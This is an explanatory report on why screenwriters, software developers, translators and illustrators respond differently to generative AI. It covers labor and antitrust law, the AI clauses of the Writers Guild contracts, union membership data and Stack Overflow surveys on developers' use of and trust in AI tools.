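# Why some professions adopt AI assistants while others organize against them

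## What is being compared: using AI, accepting it and organizing against it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or computer code in response to written requests. ChatGPT and image generators such as Midjourney brought it to the general public in 2022, and it soon reached the professions that produce text, images or code. Those professions responded differently. Most software developers now use AI assistants, many daily, and few have organized against them. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get limits on AI into their contract. Translators have worked from machine drafts for longer than almost anyone, while their rates have fallen. Illustrators have mostly opposed the tools, in public and in court.

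These differences are puzzling because the four occupations look similar from the outside. AI can now do or speed up a large share of the tasks in each. Doctors and nurses respond differently even though they often work in the same hospital with the same AI systems.

### Three different responses

This report distinguishes adoption, acceptance and collective resistance, because dividing professions into those that embrace AI and those that fight it would confuse the three. Adoption means using AI tools at work, whatever one thinks of them. Acceptance means using them willingly and judging them good for one's work. Collective resistance means joint action to limit AI or set terms for it, such as strikes, contract clauses, lawsuits, boycotts and bans.

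A translator whose agency offers her only post-editing, which means correcting a machine's draft, usually at a lower rate than translating from scratch, may do this every working day and believe that it has made both her work and her income worse. A survey of AI use would still count her as a user. An illustrator who dislikes image generators and quietly turns down every job that involves them has firmly rejected AI, but he has done it alone, and no client or AI company has to respond. A screenwriter might ask a chatbot about police procedure in the morning and vote in the afternoon for a contract that limits studios' use of AI. These actions are consistent, because her vote concerns what the studio may do to her work and is little evidence of which tools she likes.

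High use of AI is weak evidence that a profession is content with it, and so is silence, since people who cannot organize are also quiet. Whether a profession's members have reason to resist is a separate question from whether they are able to. Their ability to resist depends on bargaining power, meaning they can get employers or clients to agree to terms because refusing would hurt them.

### Substitutes and complements

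Much of the debate over why professions adopt AI or organize against it depends on the distinction in economics between substitutes and complements. Suppose a café owner needs a drawing for her menu. If she can make one with an image generator and print it, AI is a substitute for the illustrator, because she can use its output instead of his. If she hires an illustrator anyway, and the generator lets him try twenty layouts in an hour and sell her a better menu, AI is a complement, because it makes his work more valuable.

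The software is the same in both cases, but the buyers differ in how good a drawing they will accept. Whether a tool is a complement or a substitute therefore depends on the market, and can change as the output improves or as buyers get used to it. Even a complement can reduce the number of jobs. If each illustrator can produce three times as many menus but cafés want only slightly more, the trade needs fewer illustrators, even though an hour of each one's work is worth more.

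### Possible explanations

At least eight conditions could push a profession towards acceptance, grudging use or organized opposition.

1. Exposure of tasks to AI. The more of a job AI can do, the more its holders stand to gain or lose, so exposure may predict a strong response without predicting its direction.
2. Whether AI output replaces the worker's product. People may fight when a buyer can take the machine's output in place of the finished thing they sell, and go along when AI supplies only a part of it.
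3. Who keeps the gain. A salaried developer who finishes early still draws the full salary, at least until the employer raises the targets. A translator on a rate per word may face a lower rate as soon as the client starts sending machine drafts.
4. Control over use, meaning who decides whether, when and how to use AI on a task: the worker, the employer or the client. A tool that someone can pick up and put down at will may provoke less opposition than the same tool on an employer's orders.
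5. Checking cost, the time and skill that it takes to tell whether an AI output is right. A developer can run a program and watch it fail, while a mistranslated contract clause may read perfectly well.
6. Training consent, meaning whether workers agreed to, or received payment for, the use of their work to train AI models. Someone who would tolerate the tool may still object to having supplied the raw material for nothing.
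7. Authorship and professional identity. Some people chose their job for the making of the thing, and often sign what they make. For them a faster route to the finished product can be a loss.
8. Bargaining power. A profession with every reason to resist may do nothing because it can impose no cost on anyone, and a well-organized one may win terms over a modest grievance.

The first seven bear mainly on reasons to resist, and the eighth on the ability to do so.

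Beyond labor disputes, the effort of checking AI output also matters for oversight expertise, the knowledge and practice that let a person notice and correct mistakes in that output. People mostly gain this expertise by doing the work themselves, starting in an entry route, meaning the junior jobs, placements and courses that train a profession's future experts. Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice, or never acquiring it. A profession that adopts AI happily could lose its junior work without anyone objecting, and one that fights AI could keep some of that work for reasons unrelated to checking.

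### Why employees can strike and most freelancers cannot

Workers' ability to resist depends heavily on whether they are legally employees or self-employed, which US law calls being independent contractors. Hovenkamp (2026) explains why in *Antitrust and the Labor Cartel*. Workers who jointly refuse to work until their wages rise behave, in principle, like manufacturers who jointly refuse to sell below a certain price. A union is a kind of cartel, and it is lawful because legislators chose to allow it.

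Congress took several attempts to protect workers' right to organize in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 banned combinations in restraint of trade, and employers used it against unions. Unions were the defendants in twelve of the first thirteen successful lawsuits under the Act, according to the Federal Trade Commission's January 2025 *Enforcement Policy Statement on Exemption of Protected Labor Activity by Workers*. Congress exempted labor in the Clayton Act of 1914, but the courts read the exemption narrowly, and Congress widened it in the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 then gave most private-sector employees an enforceable right to form unions and bargain collectively.

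Freelancers face two obstacles to organizing. Congress excluded independent contractors from the National Labor Relations Act in 1947, and *Are You Covered?*, a guide from the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, still lists them as excluded. A publisher can therefore refuse to negotiate with a group of freelance illustrators without breaking that law. Antitrust law is the other obstacle, because a joint demand for a minimum fee can count as price-fixing.

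Antitrust law has restricted what language workers' associations can say about pay. In the 1990s the FTC upheld price-fixing charges against AIIC, the international association of conference interpreters. Its order forbade the association to circulate fee schedules for work in the United States, or to recommend fees to interpreters, translators or other language specialists. The American Translators Association now restricts more than fee schedules. Its *Antitrust Compliance Policy* generally bars members from discussing rates in the association's publications, mailing lists or social media forums, even if they don't advocate a particular rate. The association reasons that talk about rates can quickly turn into an agreement, or into something that a regulator takes for one.

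The prohibition has exceptions, and lawyers dispute their scope. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that racehorse jockeys in Puerto Rico could lawfully strike for better pay even though they were independent contractors, because, as Hovenkamp recounts, they supplied only their labor. In 1942 the Supreme Court had ruled against self-employed fishermen who held out for a higher price per pound, because it considered them sellers of fish rather than labor. The FTC sided with contractors in its 2025 statement, arguing that the antitrust exemption covers disputes over pay and conditions whatever the workers' formal status. It pointed out that when Congress removed contractors from labor law in 1947, it did not remove them from the exemption.

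In reply, the Federalist Society's *Parting Shots*, a commentary from a conservative legal organization, lists three Supreme Court decisions that denied the exemption to independent workers: the fishermen, an association of garment stitchers and a group of trial lawyers. Those decisions bind lower courts, while the FTC conceded that its statement binds no private plaintiff and no other agency. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to issuing the statement in the last days of the Biden administration and did not discuss the legal argument. He became the agency's chair days later. In November 2026 Hovenkamp still called the contractors' position "contentious".

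How this applies to the professions here is partly guesswork. A freelance translator who sells hours of work is somewhat like a jockey, while an illustrator who licenses a finished picture seems more like a fisherman. Few freelancers would want to test this in court, and the uncertainty probably deters them almost as much as a clear ban would. They can still act together in other ways, including lawsuits, lobbying and public campaigns. Screenwriters also move from project to project, but they avoid the problem because the studios hire them as employees.

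Employee status has its own limits, because American labor law builds bargaining around the single enterprise. *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing* (Fong, 2026) describes how companies use subcontracting and franchising to distance themselves from the people who do the work. McDonald's has over a million workers in its US restaurants but accepts an employer's responsibility for only 105,000 of them. One remedy is sectoral bargaining, in which workers negotiate with a whole industry at once. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, proposes it in *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* as a way to give workers more say over AI.

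Some states have also begun to let contractors organize. California, Illinois and Massachusetts have passed laws that let rideshare drivers form unions without becoming employees, and Massachusetts certified the first such union in May 2026, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Three States Pass Laws Allowing Rideshare Drivers to Form Unions* (2026). These laws do not cover translators or illustrators.

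### The European rule

The European Union starts from a similar position and has moved further from it. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between "undertakings" that restrict competition. Collective agreements between employers and employees are exempt, but even a self-employed person who works alone counts in principle as an undertaking. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Union competition law to collective agreements* (2022) set out when these workers may negotiate together.

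In the Commission's view, competition law does not apply to the collective agreements of solo self-employed people in a situation like that of employees. This group includes people who earn at least half of their work income from one client, do the same tasks alongside a client's employees, or work through digital labor platforms. For other solo self-employed people, the Commission promises only not to intervene against their agreements, provided that the client is much the stronger party. It presumes this imbalance when the client has ten or more staff or an annual turnover above €2 million, or when the workers are negotiating with representatives of a whole industry.

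A freelance translator who gets a fifth of her income from an agency with forty employees does not depend on it enough to resemble an employee. But the agency is large enough for the presumption to apply, so she and her colleagues could negotiate a common word rate with it. The European Commission's guidelines would not protect them if they agreed among themselves never to work below a certain rate, without negotiating with any client. The guidelines also don't require the agency to negotiate, and the EU's Court of Justice could read Article 101 differently. The Commission has undertaken to review the guidelines by 2030, according to *Antitrust* (2022), its press release announcing them.

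### How many workers have a union

A right to organize has little effect if workers do not use it. In 2025, 10.0% of American wage and salary workers belonged to a union, down from 20.1% in 1983, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). Including nonmembers covered by a union contract raises the share to 11.2%, or 16.5 million workers. These rates differ widely between occupations.

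| US employees, 2025 | Union members | Members plus others under a union contract |
|---|---|---|
| All wage and salary workers | 10.0% | 11.2% |
| Private sector | 5.9% | 6.8% |
| Computer and mathematical occupations | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media occupations | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical occupations | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Film and sound recording industries | 11.0% | 12.8% |

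These figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The arts and media group combines writers, translators and illustrators with athletes and broadcasters. The figures also exclude the self-employed, so the 6.6% covers the part of those professions that can most easily organize. The film industry's rate covers cinema staff as well as the people who write and shoot the films.

Unlike the freelancers, most software developers are employees with a full legal right to bargain, but fewer than one in twenty workers in their occupational group has a union contract. Pay may be part of the reason. In computer and mathematical jobs, full-time union members had median earnings of $1,665 a week in 2025, compared with $2,045 for non-union workers. In arts and media, union members earned more, with a median of $2,032 compared with $1,387 for non-union workers. The bureau warns that these comparisons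 do not control for many other differences between union and non-union workers. The samples are also small. The median for union members in arts and media was $1,549 a year earlier, and few of them are likely to have had a raise of nearly a third.

### How good the evidence is

Official union counts are among the better data on this subject. Most evidence on how workers use AI and what they think of it comes from surveys of volunteers, often recruited by a professional association or a website. People with strong feelings for or against AI are more likely to respond. Such a survey can show that many illustrators are angry, but its percentages can't be generalized to all illustrators.

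Survey wording also affects the comparison. A survey that asks whether people use or plan to use AI will produce a higher figure than one that asks about daily use, and when a survey changes its question between years, some of the apparent trend comes from the new wording. The tools have also changed. AI translation software was much weaker in 2023 than in 2026, so two professions surveyed three years apart were not really answering the same question.

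The biggest difficulty is that six occupations are too few to show how much each of eight explanations matters, especially when several often apply to the same occupation. Freelancers, for example, tend to be paid by the piece, have little control over how clients use AI and lack a union. Strikes and lawsuits also attract attention, so professions that complained but adapted are less well documented than those that went to court. Comparing doctors and nurses in the same workplace helps somewhat because they have the same employer, but they also differ in pay, training and authority.

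## Screenwriters: the 2023 strike and the contracts it produced

American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI and returned to work with written rules about it. They are employees with the right to bargain, and they belong to the Writers Guild of America (WGA), two allied unions based in Los Angeles and New York that negotiate together. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) negotiates for the studios, television networks and big streaming services. Every few years the two sides renew a contract that sets minimum pay for each kind of writing job, though established writers often negotiate more. The contract also covers credits, health insurance and residuals, the payments writers get when a film or episode runs again.

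### How AI entered the talks

The old contract ran out on May 1, 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the guild's magazine, Written By, members watched the release with "grim anticipation". Studios were already giving more work to fewer writers, and AI might let them take this further. So the guild added a proposal on AI to negotiations it would have held anyway.

When the talks failed, the WGA (2023) published *Status as of May 1, 2023*, a two-page document that set its proposals beside the studios' replies. In September the WGA (2023) issued a longer version with a third column for the settlement. These are some of the main rows.

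| Issue | Guild's proposal, May 1 | Studios' offer, May 1 | Settlement, September 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises in minimum pay over three years | 6%, 5%, 5% | 4%, 3%, 2% | 5%, 4%, 3.5% for most minimums |
| Writers on a ten-episode season | At least 8 | No minimum | At least 5, unless one person writes every episode |
| Extra residuals for widely watched streaming shows | Yes | None | A bonus if 20% of a service's US subscribers watch within 90 days |
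| AI | No AI writing or rewriting of scripts, no AI text as source material, no training on members' scripts | Annual meetings about technology | Rules on pay, credit, choice and disclosure; training left open |
| Guild's estimate of the yearly value to writers | $429 million | $86 million | $233 million |

AI comes near the end of the guild's list of proposals, after pay, staffing, length of employment and streaming. The studios made no counter-offer on staffing or on residuals tied to viewership. They also disputed some of the guild's figures, valuing their proposed raise in minimum pay at $97 million a year, while the guild valued it at about $41 million.

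In its strike call, the WGA (2023) accused the companies of opening the door to "writing as an entirely freelance profession". This fear about hiring also bears on AI, because a writer who works by the day has little say over what software a studio uses, and one who becomes an independent contractor loses the legal right to bargain over it. The demand for minimum staffing was therefore also a way to defend the guild's power to resist other changes, including AI. The studios rejected the comparison with gig work, pointing out that most television writers have a guaranteed number of weeks or episodes, with employer-paid health insurance and a pension.

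Two days after the strike began, the studios explained their position on AI in AMPTP's *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023). They argued that writers wanted to use the technology without changing how the industry decides credits, and that this was complicated because nobody can copyright AI material. They said the subject needed "a lot more discussion", and that the existing contract already limited the word "writer" to a person, so AI-generated material could not earn a writing credit.

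On August 22 the AMPTP (2023) published an offer it had made eleven days earlier, with terms on generative AI, viewing data and minimum staffing. According to 404 Media's *Disney and Netflix Concede AI Is Not a Person or a Writer*, the companies now agreed in writing that generative AI is not a person and so not a writer, and promised to tell writers when material came from AI. These terms were a good part of the eventual AI deal, yet the strike lasted another five weeks. AI was one cause of the strike, but it probably wasn't what kept the writers out to the end.

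The two sides reached a tentative agreement in late September, and writers could go back to work on September 27, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). They had been on strike for 148 days. Guild members approved the contract by 8,435 votes to 90, or 99%, according to the WGA's *2023 MBA Ratified* (2023).

### The AI clauses of 2023

Only Article 72 of the 94-page agreement deals with AI. The Los Angeles Times' *What’s really inside the Hollywood writers’ deal?* (2023) annotates the agreement line by line, and *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) also includes the full text of Article 72.

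Under the definition that opens Article 72, neither generative AI nor the older kinds of software behind visual effects is a person, so neither is a writer. Nothing they write counts as "literary material", the contract's term for the work that earns a writer pay, credit and residuals. John Rogers, a board member of the guild's western branch who had been studying AI since 2022, saw this as a matter of principle. "AI generated work is not creative work," he told LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet. The definition was a small legal step, since the studios had said in May that only a person could be a writer.

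The definition also restricts studios less than it seems to. The WGA (2023) told members that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", which is true mainly because AI text no longer counts as literary material, whoever asks for it. A studio may still generate a script with AI. Akin's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA* explains that the studio may also give that script to a writer with instructions to work from it.

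Under Article 72, a studio that gives a writer AI text cannot use it to reduce the writer's pay, credit or rights. The text does not count as "assigned material", the contract's term for an outline or earlier draft that a writer starts from. Assigned material normally lowers the fee because someone else has already done part of the job. AI text also does not count as "source material", the underlying work, such as a novel, that affects who gets credit for the story. The studio cannot use it to deny a writer "separated rights" either, which the writer of an original story keeps after selling the script and which include payments for sequels.

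These rules cover only AI text that nobody has published or exploited. A studio could in theory post a machine-written story online and then treat it like any published story, so the companies also agreed not to publish AI text for the purpose of evading the rules. The guild would have to prove that purpose, which may be difficult.

Writers may use AI if the company consents and they follow its policies. What they produce then counts as their own literary material, with full pay and credit. The company can refuse, for instance because it fears losing copyright in the result. It can't require a writer to use a program that generates text (Article 72 gives ChatGPT as an example), but it can require programs that don't write, such as a plagiarism detector.

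Writers also need permission before using AI, and studios must disclose when material they give writers came from AI. The companies agreed to meet the guild at least twice a year, if it asks, to discuss how they use AI and plan to use it. The studios had originally countered with an offer of annual meetings, and the contract doubled that frequency and added enforceable terms.

The guild won no limit on using scripts to train AI. The contract records only that the law is uncertain and that each side reserves its rights, including the right of some writers to argue that training on their scripts infringes rights they kept. Fortune (2023) wrote that the contract left the issue "up to the legal system to parse".

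### Why a studio saves nothing on an AI draft

Suppose a studio planning a $20 million film has a chatbot write a screenplay and then looks for a writer to fix it. The studio would like to call the job a rewrite. The WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026), whose rates run to May 1, 2027, sets the minimum for rewriting the screenplay of a film that costs $5 million or more at $46,152.

Article 72 includes this case as an example. The studio must pay at least the $103,822 minimum for a full screenplay, plus the $23,077 it owes when a writer starts with no assigned material. The total, $126,899, equals the minimum for an original screenplay. The two amounts are also equal for lower-budget films.

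| Film's budget | Ordinary rewrite | "Page-one" rewrite, replacing nearly everything | Rewriting an AI draft under Article 72 | Original screenplay without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million or more | $46,152 | $57,500 | $126,899 | $126,899 |
| Under $5 million | $30,273 | $31,500 | $61,990 | $61,990 |

If the studio then hires another writer to revise the result, that writer gets $46,152 for an ordinary rewrite. The studio has paid the two writers at least $173,051, the same as it would have without AI. If the AI draft had counted as a first script, the studio would have paid for two rewrites, a total of $92,304.

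The same rule applies to television scripts. If a studio gives a writer an AI-written story for an hour of network prime-time drama and asks for a script, it owes the writer the combined minimum for story and script, $47,460, rather than the $31,225 minimum for a script alone.

The job in these examples closely resembles a translator's post-editing, but the screenwriters' contract forbids the lower rate. If a useful machine draft lets the writer finish in three weeks instead of ten, the writer earns the same fee and keeps the extra time. The studio benefits from getting the script sooner, but it can't cut the fee to reflect the time saved.

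However, the clause guarantees only the minimum fee. A writer who normally gets $400,000 for a screenplay and $150,000 for a rewrite could be offered $150,000 to fix an AI draft, and Article 72 would not prevent it, because the offer exceeds the $126,899 minimum. Such writers depend on their agents to insist on the higher fee. The clause most reliably protects people who work at or near the minimum, probably including many newer writers.

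### What the clauses leave open

Article 72 controls the price of a script, not how many scripts a studio buys. A studio that used to hire three writers in turn to revise a screenplay might hire one and try out the other versions in-house with a chatbot, and every payment it made would still comply with the contract. Writers paid by the week face a similar risk, since a faster writers' room can close earlier. For them the staffing rules may matter more than the AI article. Television seasons of seven to twelve episodes need at least five writers, who must get 20 weeks of work or the full life of the room, whichever is shorter. But a studio can avoid these minimums by hiring one person to write a whole season, and AI might make that easier. The contract sets no comparable minimum number of writers for a film.

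A studio could also generate a script with AI and film it without hiring any writer, which Article 72 does not forbid. The main deterrent is copyright, because studios depend on owning their films and shows and have themselves argued that AI material cannot be copyrighted. That deterrent would weaken if the law changed or if human editing proved enough to secure copyright.

Work around the script gets little protection. Executives can use AI to summarize submissions or draft their notes to writers. The guild has responded to one such use, AI transcription of pitch meetings, by telling members to refuse it, because a transcript amounts to leaving written material behind for free (WGA, *Artificial Intelligence*, last updated November 2026). Animation, video games and podcasts fall under separate agreements, whose terms can differ.

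Enforcement depends on disclosure, because a writer who receives a weak outline may be unable to tell whether an executive or a chatbot wrote it, and the studio has a financial reason not to say. The guild asks members to report any AI they come across at work, and it can take contract disputes to arbitration. It bargained for Article 72 to protect pay and credit, and any benefit to writers' skills is a by-product.

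### The fight over training

AI training on scripts is a harder issue for the guild than pay, because striking gives it power over studios but very little over AI companies such as OpenAI, which don't need screenwriters to work for them. Studios also usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so most writers can't sue over those scripts. In December 2024 the guild wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Sony, asking them to stop what it called the theft of writers' work.

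The guild has also gone to courts and legislatures. In October 2023 its two branches sent joint comments to the US Copyright Office, and over 400 members sent their own. The guild backed a federal bill in 2024 and a California bill in 2025 that would make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on. It has also answered two European Union consultations, the later one in November 2026. In November 2025 it joined a brief in Reuters's case against Ross Intelligence, defending a district court's ruling that training on copyrighted material without consent is not fair use, the exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without a license.

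In late October 2026 the guild joined two amicus briefs supporting *The New York Times* in its suit against Microsoft and OpenAI. Unions of actors, directors and musicians signed one of them, which describes how AI developers trained on their members' scripts, programs and music without consent. Amicus briefs come from groups that are not parties to a case, so the guild can't settle the suit or collect damages from it. But if the plaintiffs win, studios would have a stronger claim to payment for their libraries, and writers could bargain for a share of it.

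Screen actors joined the writers on strike in July 2023. According to LAist, they had asked for consent and pay when AI replicates a performer, and for a ban on AI training without permission. The contract that ended their strike that November requires consent and payment for digital replicas, so both unions won more on the use of AI in production than on training.

### The 2026 contract

The union and the studios negotiated the next contract without a strike, reaching a tentative deal a few weeks before the old one expired on May 1, 2026, as NPR's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026) reported. Members approved it by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38%, according to the WGA (2026). The new contract runs to May 1, 2030, a year longer than usual. Turnout was 44% lower than in 2023, which is unsurprising since the vote wasn't needed to end a strike, but five times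 as many members voted against the contract.

Health insurance dominated the talks. According to the WGA's summary of the contract, rising costs and the industry's contraction had strained the fund that insures writers and their families. In-network costs had risen by 13% a year since 2019, while fewer writers had jobs and more relied on coverage they had earned earlier. Studios pay the fund a percentage of writers' earnings, so it loses income when writers lose work. The companies agreed to raise their contribution from 13% of earnings to 16.25% and then to 16.75%, and to pay it on a larger part of high fees. The guild puts the additional company contributions at $280 million over the contract.

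Members made concessions in return. From 2027, those on the main health plan will pay higher premiums, and their annual out-of-pocket maximum for in-network care will rise from $1,000 to $2,500. In July 2027, the earnings needed to qualify will rise from 100% to 110% of the minimum for an hour of prime-time drama, to $53,773. Most pay minimums rise by 1.5% in the first year and 3% in each of the next three, well below the 5% first-year raise in the 2023 contract. These terms probably account for much of the larger "no" vote.

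AI took up one paragraph of the summary. The 2023 protections all continue, and the guild gained one new right. If a company licenses writers' scripts, or the films and shows made from them, to train a commercial generative AI system that will produce output, it must notify the guild in writing. The guild may then ask to discuss the license, including any payment for writers. The contract does not ban training without a license, although some news aggregators reported that it does. The studios keep the power to license, and the guild has no guarantee of a share.

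The new right applies only when a company licenses scripts, so a studio that trains its own model on its own library would seem to owe no notice. It also doesn't cover AI developers who take scripts without permission. Still, a union that learns of a license, which it might never have done before 2026, can object publicly and prepare a demand for the next contract.

### Fewer writers at work

The writers who won these protections have much less work than they had in 2022. The guild's annual report for 2023 lists 5,501 writers with earnings, down 19.5% in a year, and their total earnings fell by 32%, according to TheWrap's *Writers’ Earnings Plunged 32% After WGA Strike, Decline of ‘Peak TV’* (2024). Work had not recovered by 2025, when 27% fewer members of the guild's western branch reported earnings than at the 2022 peak, according to WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren’t Spinning A Tale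 This Time*, a short brief on a report in the trade paper Deadline.

Television accounts for much of the decline. In an April 2025 employment snapshot, the WGA counted 228 series under its contract in the 2023–24 season, down from 362 the season before. Writing jobs on those series fell 42%, from 3,138 to 1,819.

Most of the evidence points to causes other than AI. The guild's snapshot attributes the losses to the decline of cable, the streaming companies' retreat after a boom, and the strike, which shortened the season, and does not mention AI. Meredith Stiehm, who was president of the western branch, told NPR (2024) that the downturn began in 2022, when Netflix lost subscribers and the streaming services began cutting back. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. If the figures for 2023 and 2025 count the same membership, about seven-tenths of the drop had happened by the end of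 2023, before AI could have replaced many writers.

Entertainment employment in Los Angeles fell by 25% between 2022 and 2025, according to Otis College of Art and Design research that the World Socialist Web Site (2026) quotes from *The Hollywood Reporter*. That is close to the 27% decline for writers, even though it includes crew members whose work no chatbot can do. If text generators had been the main cause of the decline, writers should have lost far more than set builders.

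The guild's figures show that television writing job losses fell almost evenly across the ranks. Staff writers and story editors, the junior ranks, held 26% of the jobs in 2022–23 and 25% the next season. This is a rough check on whether AI hit junior writers first, as one might expect if studios were giving it the simpler writing.

The evidence for film writing is less clear. The number of films released under the guild's contract barely changed, from 198 in 2022 to 197 in 2024, but the number of screenwriters working in the first three quarters of the year fell by 15%. This could mean that studios ordered fewer rewrites, perhaps because AI helped them do without. But scripts for films released in 2024 were usually written years earlier, so a cut in new projects unrelated to AI could also explain the drop in working writers while releases held steady. Average earnings per working screenwriter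 also rose by about 10% over the same period, from roughly $183,000 to $202,000, whereas cheap AI drafts would be expected to lower pay.

This detail ends in 2024, and the models available to studios in 2026 write far better than those of two years earlier. The 27% figure for 2025 is not broken down by cause. AI may have taken some of the more recent jobs, or kept some from coming back, but it is impossible to tell how many from the published numbers. According to these numbers, screenwriters lost a great many jobs for other reasons while a strong AI contract was in force.

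### Writers outside the guild

Most people who write for a living have no such contract. Many are freelancers who write books, speeches, articles or marketing copy for clients, and they make their own individual decisions about AI. A 2025 survey by Gotham Ghostwriters, an American agency that matches clients with ghostwriters, found that 61% of respondents used AI, and that users and non-users differed sharply.

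Screenwriters may well be just as divided over the tools, but they can support Article 72 without agreeing about them. An enthusiast can use a chatbot with the studio's consent, and a colleague who loathes it can refuse. Both have an interest in stopping studios from paying only a rewrite fee for work on a machine's first draft, which probably helped the contract win 99% of the vote. A ghostwriter asked to polish a client's AI manuscript has the same interest but has to negotiate the price alone.

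## Software developers: wide use and conditional trust

Like screenwriters, most software developers are employees with a legal right to bargain over AI, but few have used that right. Developers adopted AI tools early, often on their own initiative. Coding assistants suggest the next lines while a developer types, and chatbots write short programs on request. With coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a developer describes a task, and the agent reads the existing code, changes several files, runs the result and tries again if something breaks.

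The best-known record of how developers feel about these tools is the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The survey has included questions about AI since 2023.

### Four years of survey answers

The usage figures below come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), and the latest opinion figure comes from its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026).

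| Year | Use AI tools | Have a favorable view of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 77% |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% |
| 2026 | Question changed | 62% |

Use rose by 35 percentage points in two years while favorable views fell by 17. Unfavorable views rose from 6% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. Early users of a new tool tend to be people who expect to like it, so some of the fall in favorable views probably came from less enthusiastic developers starting to use the tools. Developers had also had time to run into the tools' faults.

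Developers' opinion of AI tools recovered slightly in 2026, as the share with a "very favorable" view rose from 23% to 32%. The unfavorable share also edged up, to 21.5%, even though most developers use the tools.

Stack Overflow changed its survey question about AI use in 2026. Respondents previously said whether they used AI in their "development process", but now they select the kinds of AI tool they use at work, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). The survey also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession. Use has almost certainly kept growing, but comparing a 2026 figure with the earlier 79% would not separate that growth from the effect of the new wording.

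The change matters more for trust. In July 2025 Stack Overflow issued a press release headlined *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). Fifteen months later it reported that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". Very little of that increase can be taken at face value, because the two surveys asked different questions.

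Respondents to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) rated how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output, on a scale from high trust to high distrust with a neutral midpoint. Trust was 33%, close to the 31% in the later comparison, and distrust was 46%. In 2026 respondents instead chose between descriptions of when they trust AI.

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
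| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% combines every answer that contains the words "I trust it". A developer who thinks AI code is often wrong but uses it because she can run it to check might have ticked "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026 she would have ticked an answer that counts toward the 87%, without having changed her mind. Counting only the people who trust AI for many tasks gives 23%, but using that to claim a fall from 33% would be no more legitimate than using the 87% to claim a rise. The separate answers are more useful. Nearly half of developers say their trust depends on being able to check the output, and one in fifteen would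 rely on AI for important decisions.

The sample may also not represent the profession. The 2026 survey drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries, down from over 49,000 in 2025, and only about 14,300 people answered the question on trust. Respondents choose to take part, and Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Many developers now visit the site less because a chatbot answers their simple questions, so heavy AI users may be less likely to see the invitation. People who still spend time there may also have a grievance against AI tools. Stack Overflow complains in *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) that these tools draw on its members' answers and don't always credit them. Both effects would make the survey less favorable to AI than the profession is, though nobody has measured by how much.

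### Where developers let AI work

In the same Stack Overflow survey, developers' use of AI reflects the condition about checking. Of those who use AI, 67% use it to generate code in areas they already know and 61% to find and fix bugs. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live software that customers depend on.

Developers may use AI assistants more in areas they know because they can see when a suggestion is wrong. In an unfamiliar area, they would have to learn the subject before they could judge the answer. The figure could also reflect how much of their time developers spend on familiar code. The low figure for production systems is easier to interpret. A bug in a draft takes a few minutes to fix, but a bad change to a live payment system can stop a company from taking money, and the developer finds out at the same time as the customers.

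Developers made a similar distinction a year earlier, when models were weaker. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 76% had no plans to use AI for deployment and monitoring and 59% had none for reviewing code, compared with 29% for writing it. The most common complaint, from 66%, was about solutions that were almost right, which are more trouble than plainly broken code because they run despite their errors.

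Agents are a harder test of this caution because they are sold as tools that work unsupervised. Stack Overflow polled 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026 for *Agents on a leash*. Of those polled, 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in the 2025 survey, and daily use had risen from 14% to 37%. The 2026 poll was smaller and covered a somewhat different group, so the size of these increases is approximate. Even so, 63% of respondents rarely or never let an agent run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval. Developers seem to have been handing over much more of the coding while keeping the final say.

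### Why most developers accept the tools

Pay is a large part of why developers use AI so widely. Most earn a salary, so the employer takes most of the gain from AI by getting more work from the same people, but developers can at least expect that using the tool won't cut this month's pay.

Developers also have a good deal of control over how they use AI assistants. An assistant's suggestion appears in gray on the screen, and the developer can accept it, edit it or type something else. Many try several products and keep the one they like. Firms limit this freedom, since they usually buy the tools centrally after legal and security reviews, and in 2025 28% of respondents told Stack Overflow that company rules kept them from using agents. But a developer who is barred from using a tool she wants has a different kind of grievance from a translator whose client insists that she start from a machine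 draft.

Code is also unusually easy to check. Developers routinely write automated tests, small programs that run the code on known cases and report wrong results. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that calculates shipping charges. Her forty existing tests run in a few seconds, two fail on overseas orders, and she sends the failures back to the agent. If the new code turns out badly, version control (software that records every change) lets her return to yesterday's code. But tests miss mistakes they don't cover, such as a rule for islands that nobody thought of, and they are a poor measure of whether the next person will understand the code, so a thorough check still needs someone who understands the program. In 2025, 45% of respondents complained that debugging AI code took more time.

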